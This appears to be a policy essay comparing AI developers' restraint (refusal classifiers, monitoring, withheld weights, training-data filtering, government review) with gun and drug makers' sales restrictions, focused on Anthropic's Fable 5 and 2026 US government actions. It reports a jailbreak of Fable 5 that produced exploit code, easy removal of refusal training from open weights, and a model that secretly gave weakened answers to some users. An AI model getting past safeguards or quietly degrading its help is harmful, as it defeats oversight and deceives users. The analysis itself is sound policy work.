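A developer can publish weights it has withheld, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but it can't take back weights it has published. To illustrate how much this can matter with invented numbers, suppose a model would bring the public 1 unit of benefit a month, with a 10% chance that it would also do 20 units of harm a month, and that three months of testing or use would reveal which. Publishing the weights immediately has an expected value of 1 − 2 = −1 a month, or −24 over two years. Testing for three months and publishing only if the model turns out harmless gives a 90% chance of 21 months of benefit, or +18.9. Selling access immediately and shutting the model down if it proves harmful gives −3 for the first three months and +18.9 afterwards, or +15.9. Nearly all the difference between publishing immediately and the other two options comes from being able to stop.

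This advantage shrinks once an equally capable model is available to download. The harm and most of the benefit then happen whatever the developer does, so three months of careful testing protects almost nobody. Anthropic may already be in this position with some of Mythos Preview's capabilities. Keeping the model's weights private has probably done little to stop people writing exploits since GLM-5.3 came out in August, but as of late October it still denied them a model that was better at carrying out long attacks unaided.

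## Refusals inside a general-purpose model compared with not selling

A developer that keeps its weights private can sell access to a model and still block some uses of it. More bluntly, a shop can stop selling a product, as two large American retailers did with guns and ammunition in 2018 and 2019.

### Guns at Dick's and Walmart

On 28 February 2018, two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, Dick's Sporting Goods stopped selling assault-style rifles and high-capacity magazines at all its stores. It also stopped selling any guns to people under 21, according to the Associated Press' *Dick’s to stop selling assault-style rifles in its stores* (2018). Customers 21 and older could still buy hunting rifles and shotguns. The gunman had bought a shotgun at Dick's three months earlier but used a different weapon in the attack.

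Dick's turned about $5 million worth of its unsold rifles into scrap metal instead of sending them back to the manufacturers, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported. By October 2019 it had also removed all guns from 125 of its 727 main stores.

Estimates of the cost vary by a factor of two. Dick's own figure was $150 million in lost sales, or 1.7% of annual revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Restricting Gun Sales Cost Dick's $150 Million Last Year* (2019). Seven months later Davidson (2019) gave $250 million, and Wahba (2019), in *How Dick’s sporting goods is building a post-gun future*, put the loss at about $300 million for 2018. The figures may count different things, since a hunter who leaves over gun policy also stops buying boots and jackets. Wahba reports that the customers went to Cabela's, Bass Pro and many local dealers. The r in the substitution formula was probably close to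 1 for anyone who lived near another gun shop.

Walmart stopped selling AR-15 rifles in 2015, citing weak sales, which makes that decision a commercial cancellation. Its 2019 decision is a better example of restraint. On 3 September, a month after a gunman attacked one of its stores in El Paso, Texas, Walmart announced that it would stop selling handgun ammunition and some rifle ammunition, including two calibres that military-style weapons use. It would also end handgun sales in Alaska, the last state where it sold them. It would keep selling hunting rifles and their ammunition, according to WBUR (2019).

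Unlike Dick's, Walmart sold its remaining stock first. Fortune (2019) reported that Walmart expected its share of the ammunition market to fall from about 20% to between 6% and 9%. KFF Health News' *Walmart Wades Further Into Gun Politics With Decision To Stop Selling Ammunition* cites a Los Angeles Times estimate that the whole market was worth about $2 billion a year, so Walmart was giving up roughly $220 million to $280 million a year in sales. But it sold only about 2% of American firearms, and most buyers went to independent gun shops and gun shows anyway.

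Anyone could check these promises by asking for a box of ammunition in a store, but that didn't make them permanent. Dick's had already removed assault-style rifles from its stores once, after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. The following year it began selling them again through a new chain, Field & Stream, according to Sports Illustrated's *Dick’s Sporting Goods Ends Sale of Assault-Style Rifles After Florida School Shooting* (2018). The chain had 35 stores by 2018. The rifles were in plain view there, but a customer who visited only Dick's would have thought the company had stopped selling them.

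### One model with two sets of safeguards

Unlike a rifle, a model can work differently for different buyers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and supplied Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to selected partners in Project Glasswing.

Fable 5's classifiers cover distillation attempts as well as hacking, biology and chemistry. Users get a notice whenever Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and they lose only the difference between the two models. At launch, Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, although the testers weren't trying to bypass them.

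Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company blocks many requests it believes are harmless. A classifier makes mistakes, mostly on requests near the line between what it allows and what it blocks. If the developer draws that line well short of the dangerous requests, a user who gets slightly past it still reaches only harmless material. Anthropic calls the gap between the line and the dangerous requests a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

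The bypass that led the government to act in June shows the purpose of the margin. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic, the bypass reached only the margin. The company had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted its models back on sale. It also says that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

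Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The 99% applies to one technique that Anthropic knew about and had trained the classifier to catch, so it doesn't measure the share of all harmful requests that Fable 5 blocks.

Broader tests at launch were encouraging but incomplete. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid competition without finding a universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Fable 5 answered none of an outside partner's harmful single requests, even when the partner combined them with 30 publicly known bypasses.

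False alarms will probably outnumber real ones in any system like this, because attackers are rare. If one session in 10,000 belongs to an attacker and the classifiers flag 5% of sessions, they will flag 50,000 out of a million. At most 100 of those belong to attackers, so at least 99.8% of the flagged sessions are harmless.

### What each safeguard can and can't do

Refusal training changes the model's weights, so it needs no separate system and is part of every copy of the model. But the model can judge a request only from the conversation. It can refuse a task when the user states a criminal purpose, then help with the same task when the user gives no purpose.

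Classifiers are easier to update. Anthropic had its new one ready within 18 days of the government's order, without retraining Fable 5. But classifiers also have trouble judging purpose, because dangerous and useful research can look identical. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug. To develop it, scientists isolated the toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

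Account checks deal with that problem by identifying the user, so a developer can answer a question from a vetted vaccine researcher and refuse the same question from a stranger. Anthropic has set up such verification programmes for security specialists and life scientists. They work for a few thousand professionals willing to send in documents, but the company doesn't know who most of its ordinary customers are. Anthropic cut everyone off after the June order because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Distillers have also used thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

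Monitoring means searching past traffic for patterns that no single request reveals, such as a spying campaign split into innocent-looking steps. Anthropic keeps all customer inputs to Fable 5 for 30 days for this purpose. Monitoring can lead to a ban, but it can't undo an answer the model has already given. Customers also lose some privacy. Microsoft removed Fable 5 from a tool for its staff because the 30-day rule conflicted with its internal standard, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic has since designed a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account.

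Developers combine these measures, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If three layers each missed 10% of harmful requests, and missed them independently, only 0.1% would get past all three. But the layers aren't fully independent. A request that looks like ordinary research may get past the trained refusals, the classifier and a human reviewer for the same reason, in which case the extra layers add little.

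### How refusals compare with an empty shelf

When a shop stops selling a rifle, no customer can buy that rifle there, however they ask. The nearest AI equivalent is Mythos Preview between April and June 2026, when the public couldn't send the model any requests. Refusals are less complete because users can sometimes get around them, and Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. But refusals can cover a wider range than the shops' bans, which applied only to a narrow list of goods. Dick's went on selling shotguns, and Walmart went on selling rifles. A developer can block an entire subject, as Anthropic nearly did with biology.

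The two kinds of restraint affect legitimate users differently. A hunter who wanted a rifle that one retailer had stopped selling could drive to another shop. Withholding a whole model denies it to programmers, translators and accountants who have no interest in hacking. Refusals leave most of those people unaffected but heavily restrict a few professions. Fable 5 was close to useless for biologists at launch because its classifiers blocked almost every question in their field. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the blocking of harmless science questions among users' main complaints about the model. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to withhold it from everyone for weeks or months while improving the classifiers.

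Outsiders can test refusals with less effort than it takes to visit 700 shops. Anyone with an account can send a request and see what happens, and institutes such as AISI can send thousands. But they learn only about the requests they try, and a developer can hide a restriction in a way that a shop can't. For example, the technical report on Fable 5 disclosed that if a user asked for help building a frontier model, Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user.

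Willison (2026) quotes the passage from the 319-page document, which includes an estimate that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the restriction or an ordinary mistake caused it. Outsiders knew about the restriction only because Anthropic had disclosed it. The day after the launch, following protests from researchers, the company announced that it would make these interventions visible (Fortune, 2026), but it kept the restriction.

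A developer can also loosen its refusals for every customer overnight by changing a threshold on its own computers. So far Anthropic has announced the main changes to Fable. The table shows which requests Anthropic blocked at launch and what it changed later.

| Subject | At launch in June 2026 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Blocked both searching for flaws and writing exploits | Fable 5.1 can search for flaws but not write exploits |
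| Biology | Blocked almost everything | From August, Fable 5 answers many more everyday health and school questions, but not professional research questions |
| Building frontier models | Secretly weakened the answers | Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice |

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has made its refusals more accurate or loosened its restrictions, because users see fewer refusals either way. Anthropic's August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The company says this mostly removed false alarms, and its continued refusal to help with virology, toxicology and molecular design supports that account.

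Hacking is a mixed case. Fable 5.1 interrupts programmers about 60% less often than Fable 5 did, partly because it is now allowed to search for software flaws, a use that was blocked in June. Allowing this may well be sensible, since defenders need to find flaws and Mythos Preview's advantage at finding them was already doubtful. But it partly ends the restraint, and it appears in a section of the launch page about making the safeguards more precise.

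Customers can see when a store starts selling a rifle again, but to detect a change in a model's refusals, someone has to send the same set of test requests every few weeks and keep the results. An outside institute could do this cheaply and publish the share of requests blocked in each category. It would have to keep the requests private, because otherwise the developer could train its classifiers to pass the test.

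### When anyone can download the weights

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. AISI says that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, which the developer gives up by publishing the weights. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but AISI says that anyone who has them can often easily reverse it.

Some open-weight models refuse very little to begin with. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web.

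CAISI's results were less stark. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and publicly known bypasses had little effect on its refusals. It refused none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits over many steps. On sensitive biology questions, it answered more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese ones. Z.AI had therefore done some refusal training, and the two sets of results are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to openly bad intentions. Such refusals would stop a careless amateur but not an attacker who hides their purpose.

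CAISI also treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because it tested only typed requests, not changes to the weights. Z.AI released the later GLM-5.3 under a permissive licence (the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), so people may legally alter that model and share the result.

Theft would have a similar effect on a closed model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights without its classifiers would have something close to Mythos 5. Strong refusals reduce the risk from customers but not the harm that stolen weights could do. By contrast, once Dick's had scrapped its stock of assault-style rifles, a burglar would have found none there to steal.

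### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can make a restraint survive a model's publication by keeping the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data and training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to teach the finished models the missing material by training them on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by other methods, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

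In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering worked better as the models got larger, though even their largest was tiny compared with a frontier model.

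Filtering has a serious gap. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool. A model that can read and reason well may not need to have memorised much.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is also likely to suit some dangers better than others. Knowledge about particular pathogens is found in a fairly distinct body of text. Hacking skill grows out of programming skill, and Z.AI improved GLM-5.3's hacking by letting it practise, so removing hacking manuals might achieve little. A developer that wanted a model to be good at coding but bad at exploits would need a different method, and nobody has shown one that works on frontier models.

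Filtering is the safeguard closest to not making the product, so it has some of the same drawbacks. Anthropic can lift Mythos 5's restrictions for a vetted biologist because the model still has the ability, whereas a developer that had filtered the ability out would have to train a second model for that customer. One company's filtering also doesn't stop people from downloading another company's unfiltered model.

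### Whether a refusal counts as a moratorium

Some people would say that a company can't be holding back a product it sells to everyone. On this view, Anthropic's moratorium ended when Fable 5 went on sale, and the refusals are only a safety feature, just as a child-proof cap on a bottle of bleach is a safety feature and not a refusal to sell bleach.

The critics can also point to how much now depends on the safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users can easily get round Fable 5's safeguards, the public has roughly what Anthropic meant to withhold. From June, an attacker could use a paid account and a bypass instead of needing a partner's account or a stolen copy of the model.

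Drug makers have restricted particular uses of a product they still sold, much as AI developers do when they sell a general-purpose model that refuses some requests. Lundbeck kept selling pentobarbital to hospitals while blocking its use in executions, which would ordinarily count as restraint.

The reply is right about the category. Anthropic had a finished model and a price, so it could have sold Mythos 5 to everybody, and a seller who didn't care about hacking would have. Anthropic instead doubled the staff working on hacking safeguards in the month before the launch and annoyed thousands of biologists. So blocking hacking and dangerous biology in Fable 5 passes both parts of the test for restraint.

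But the comparison makes Fable 5's refusals look slightly more effective than they are. Anthropic screens requests, so attackers can practise getting theirs through, whereas a prison gained nothing by rewording its order because Lundbeck screened the buyers themselves. Mythos 5, with its list of approved organisations, is much closer to Lundbeck's programme.

Not every refusal built into a model shows restraint by its developer. A seller who cared only about money would also block distillation, because it helps competitors copy the product. The same is true, at least in part, of Fable 5's restriction on building frontier models. Anthropic justified it by the danger of AI speeding up its own development, but the company's terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if this danger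 is real, the leading company should stop using its own best model for such work and let everyone else have it. Anthropic would bear the burden of that policy, whereas the restriction it chose falls mostly on other people.

Anthropic seems to treat refusals and not selling as substitutes. It released Fable 5 once it judged the classifiers good enough. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

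## Governments as sponsors, gatekeepers and customers of restraint

Dick's and Walmart decided for themselves which guns to stop selling. In March 2000, Smith & Wesson, then the largest American gun maker, accepted limits on its sales as part of a deal with the federal government. Despite this official backing, it came much closer to ruin than either retailer did.

### Smith & Wesson's agreement

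At the time, 32 cities and other governments were suing Smith & Wesson over gun deaths, according to AP's *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*. The federal housing department, HUD, was also threatening a class action on behalf of the country's 3,200 public housing authorities. On 17 March the company signed an agreement with the Clinton administration, two states, and 11 cities and counties, all listed in the Treasury Department's *Clinton Administration and State and Local Governments Reach Breakthrough Gun Safety Agreement*.

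Smith & Wesson promised to sell a lock with every gun within 60 days and to build one into every gun within 24 months. It also promised to spend 2% of its firearms revenue on "smart guns", which fire only for an authorised user, and to use the technology in all new models within 36 months. The terms closest to a product moratorium applied to dealers. To carry the company's guns, they had to stop selling semi-automatic assault weapons and large-capacity magazines. Their customers could still buy several handguns at once, but could take only one home that day and had to wait 14 days for the rest.

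Some terms depended on what competitors did. HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury* committed the company to putting smart-gun technology in all its new firearms if the eight largest manufacturers agreed. The company would also match any stricter deal that other manufacturers signed, if they and Smith & Wesson together made at least half of American handgun sales. A company can use clauses like these to offer more restraint without bearing the cost alone.

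In return, the governments agreed to drop their lawsuits against the company. HUD announced that it would direct housing authorities to prefer guns from companies that accepted the terms, and three mayors urged local governments to apply the same preference when buying guns for their police. HUD (2000) claimed that law enforcement agencies bought more than a quarter of all firearms, so the preference could have been valuable.

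But most gun buyers were private citizens, and many were furious. The NRA (2000), the country's main gun-rights group, called the deal "a futile act of craven self-interest", and gun owners boycotted the company. Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history critical of the gun industry, cites a fall in sales of nearly 40%, and a company spokesman told AP that sales had dropped by roughly half. If the police bought a quarter of Smith & Wesson's guns, in line with HUD's figure for the industry, they would have had to buy 2.2 times as many as before to make up for a 40% loss among other customers.

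Dick's could still sell tents and running shoes to people who didn't care about its gun policy, but Smith & Wesson sold little besides guns. It laid off about 125 workers in October, and its chief executive, Ed Shultz, lost his job. In May 2001 its British owner, Tomkins, sold it for $15 million, having paid $112.5 million in 1987. The boycott doesn't explain the whole drop in price, because the buyer also took on the company's liability for the remaining lawsuits.

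No competitor followed. Glock joined the negotiations briefly, considered signing after the announcement, and then refused. By May 2000, the other gun makers had stopped negotiating and were waiting for the November election, hoping George W. Bush would win, according to news reports that HUD (2000) answered in a statement. Opponents in Congress proposed budget amendments that would have barred HUD from enforcing the agreement.

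Bush took office ten months after Smith & Wesson signed the agreement, and his administration let it lapse. Its terms called for enforcement "as a court order and as a contract." In August 2001, however, a HUD official described it as a memorandum of understanding that bound neither side, according to *HUD Not Enforcing S&W Agreement*, a news story reposted on a gun forum. The company was still a defendant in many lawsuits at the time. In 2005 Congress gave gun makers broad protection from such suits, which removed the threat that had led Smith & Wesson to negotiate.

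Smith & Wesson may not have given up much. Under its own interpretation of the agreement, published in April 2000, most of the terms described what it already did, and dealers had to follow the rules only for Smith & Wesson products. The Violence Policy Center, which favours gun control, called the settlement a sham on these grounds in *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000). If the group was right, the company suffered a boycott over restrictions that were mostly not new.

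A government sponsors a restraint only as long as it remains interested in it. A contract does little to change this if the government has to enforce it. Smith & Wesson's competitors understood better than it did that they only had to wait for an election.

### Promises to the White House

American governments have sponsored restraint in AI in much the same way. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. In October, Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The companies' promises didn't formally depend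 on the order, but they had made them to an administration that was no longer in power.

Trump's own scheme began on 2 June 2026 with another executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. The government would therefore have seen a model like Mythos Preview before Anthropic's fifty or so partners did. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The government can also help choose the first partners. The order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence for AI models.

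Officials presented the framework to companies at the White House on 4 August but didn't publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the government would keep the model in a high-security environment during the review and limit the developer's own staff from using it. If officials apply that rule strictly, it would restrict internal use as well as sales.

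Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, so their developers would not have to wait for a review. If these models trail closed ones by about four months, a review that delays a launch by the full 30 days uses up about a quarter of the closed developer's lead. The developer loses less if it can finish its own preparations during the review, but that may be difficult if its staff can't use the model.

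On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he wants the government to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Those that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems by themselves.
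2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement.

None of the four obliges a company to withhold a model, and the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility.

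The accord requires less of its signatories than the government required of Smith & Wesson. It has no oversight commission with outside members or clause that tightens the terms when enough competitors sign. It does have six signatories instead of one, so no company has to explain to its customers why it alone gave in. But the signatories are all American, and the sponsor may lose interest quickly. Trump vowed on the same day not to "stifle" the technology, and he could drop a voluntary accord without asking Congress or a court.

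### The export order of June 2026

The government acted as a gatekeeper when it ordered Anthropic, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including the many on Anthropic's staff. In response, Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans.

Anthropic, the main source for the government's reasons, attributes the order to the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported, which Anthropic considered minor. The White House didn't respond to Albergotti, who raised the possibility of "political retribution" for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. He also pointed out that if the order reflected a general policy, other American developers would face the same restriction, which might make frontier models unprofitable to build, and even illegal to build for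 teams with foreign members.

The restriction did not become a general policy. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. The company also published a list of commitments to the government, including earlier access to new models and their safeguards, dedicated staff, and computing power for official tests. Anthropic said some of these continued existing work and others were new. As in the Smith & Wesson negotiations, a company in trouble with the government offered cooperation and got relief. Anthropic's account doesn't make clear whether the commitments were a condition of the relief.

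The government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that month. Companies had shared unreleased models with official testers before June, so the order can't be the only cause of this cooperation. But a developer that has watched a competitor lose its two best products for 18 days has a strong incentive to show the government its next model before releasing it.

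The government may be using this influence more than the June executive order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime." He doesn't name the models. If he is right, when an American developer delays a model, the public may not know whether the company chose to wait or an official told it to.

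### Europe's powers

The EU's AI Act sets out the European Commission's powers as a gatekeeper in published law. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against companies that supply general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with $30 billion in turnover would be $900 million.

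The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer that keeps a model out of Europe reduces its exposure to these powers. This legal reason for withholding a model can have little to do with how buyers might use it, and the drug makers didn't have it. A withdrawal order is less effective against an open-weight model, because the Commission can fine the developer but can't recall the copies.

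### The request to pause code-breaking research

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies hadn't cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and use it to break American codes.

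VandeHei couldn't establish whether every company agreed. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that all three did, and that Anthropic had held back since October and Google had nearly stopped in November. News of OpenAI's pause came out on 30 November. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

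A request like this one can make restraint easier than it would be for a company acting alone. If Anthropic had stopped this research by itself, it would have had to worry that OpenAI or Google was continuing. The NSA could ask all three companies at the same time, and it had the expertise to judge what they had found. The companies also stopped early, before they had a finished method that could be stolen. However, nobody has reported a similar pause by a Chinese developer, and the American companies are only a short time ahead of the best open-weight models.

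As a sponsor, the NSA has interests of its own. It protects American networks, which gives it a reason to get weak encryption replaced quickly, and in early December it publicly warned organisations to upgrade. It also reads foreign communications, for which an undisclosed weakness can be very useful. Reuters reported that the agency was considering rules that would give it the first look at any significant finding and require security clearances for sensitive work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the possible rules include limits on what commercial AI users can do to find weaknesses in encryption. Such rules would turn a voluntary pause into a lasting restriction and give one agency considerable control over who learns about flaws in everyone's software. To its credit, the agency has so far used what it learned to warn people.

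### The Pentagon as a customer

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February.

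In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain instead of simply ending the contract. He used two laws on national security risks from suppliers. The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and contractors could no longer use them for Pentagon work. Trump banned the company's products throughout the government, and Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

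Anthropic argues that AI isn't yet reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law should decide what the military does, and that a supplier with objections might let its software fail during an operation. An official memorandum cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad as a sign that the company might stop its software from working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no "kill switch".

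OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also contained limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule and tied those limits largely to existing law and policy. The Pentagon could therefore replace at least some of what Anthropic withheld. In the substitution formula, r depends on whether OpenAI would refuse the uses that Anthropic had ruled out, and outsiders can't see enough of the classified work to know.

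The courts have split over the designations. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation made under the narrower law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

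Katsas's reasoning matters for any developer that builds refusals into a model. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive, and that it accepted Anthropic's noble intentions but considered only what the company does. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. On this reading, a developer can be a security risk because it can adjust its model's refusals, an ability that developers treat as a safety feature.

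Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby verbs in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, the law doesn't apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary idea of sabotage, though the majority is right that a failure in combat does the same damage whatever the motive.

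The designation stayed in force after the ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering an appeal. WIRED expected years of litigation over both decisions. Four days after the company lost in Washington, Amodei was at the White House to sign the accord, so the government was asking Anthropic to promise some restraints while punishing it for another.

### How governments change the incentives

The drug maker Lundbeck and the seed company Monsanto dealt with governments that had less power over them or mostly agreed with them. Lundbeck's main opponents were US state prison departments, which bought little and had no practical way to penalise a Danish company. Britain and Italy wanted the drugs kept out of executions, and American drug regulators blocked some foreign substitutes. Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell seeds whose crops produce sterile seed, and in 2000 the members of the UN's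 biodiversity convention recommended that countries not approve field tests of such seeds until scientists knew more about the risks.

The American government has much more power over Anthropic. It can stop exports of a model, review the next one, and keep contractors from using Claude on military work. It also badly wants Anthropic's frontier models because they are useful for spying and war, whereas no government depended on sterile seeds in that way.

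Refusing a government customer can cost an AI company more than the contract, whereas Lundbeck risked only the sales it gave up. Those sales were a tiny share of Lundbeck's total, and the Pentagon contract was similarly small for Anthropic. Even if paid in full in one year, it was worth less than 1% of the company's annualised revenue of $30 billion in the spring of 2026. But suppose an AI company expects a 10% chance that refusing a $200 million contract will bring a designation costing it $3 billion. The expected penalty is $300 million, so refusing costs it $500 million on average. The 10% and the $3 billion are invented, but every designation that survives in court gives the next company a reason to raise its estimate of the chance of being designated.

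A government can also lower the commercial cost of restraint by turning one company's restraint into a rule for everyone. Competitors then can't take the customers that the company turns away, and the substitution rate falls to whatever foreign developers, open-weight models and rule-breakers can supply. A company that expects such a rule has a reason to go first, since it will already comply when the rule arrives. In 2000, gun makers expected no such rule, so they waited.

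Official review may also make a company less willing to delay a model on its own judgement. Once the government has examined a model and raised no objection, a developer with doubts may find it harder to justify a delay to its investors. The company may treat approval as permission to release, even though an official test of hacking skills can't settle whether the model is safe in other respects. Because the current reviews are secret, it is hard to find out how often this happens.

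### Do voluntary schemes delay a law?

Critics of the White House's approach object that it substitutes promises for legislation. Sacks's reaction to the accord lends them some support, since an official who thinks the companies have accepted responsibility has little reason to ask Congress for a law. The accord says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it sets no date or condition for them.

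The critics also think private arrangements favour large companies. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing where officials discussed the August framework, according to a person familiar with the meeting. Smaller developers and those that publish weights told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Developers left out of the arrangements face no review and can launch when they like, but they can't plan around thresholds they haven't seen, or find out why a competitor's partners got early access and their own did not.

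Critics who want more regulation and critics who want less both object to the arrangement's secrecy, which suggests that the case against secrecy doesn't depend on how strict the rules should be. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable rules, argues that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is wary of regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who also objects to the secrecy, is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would move oversight to a civilian agency.

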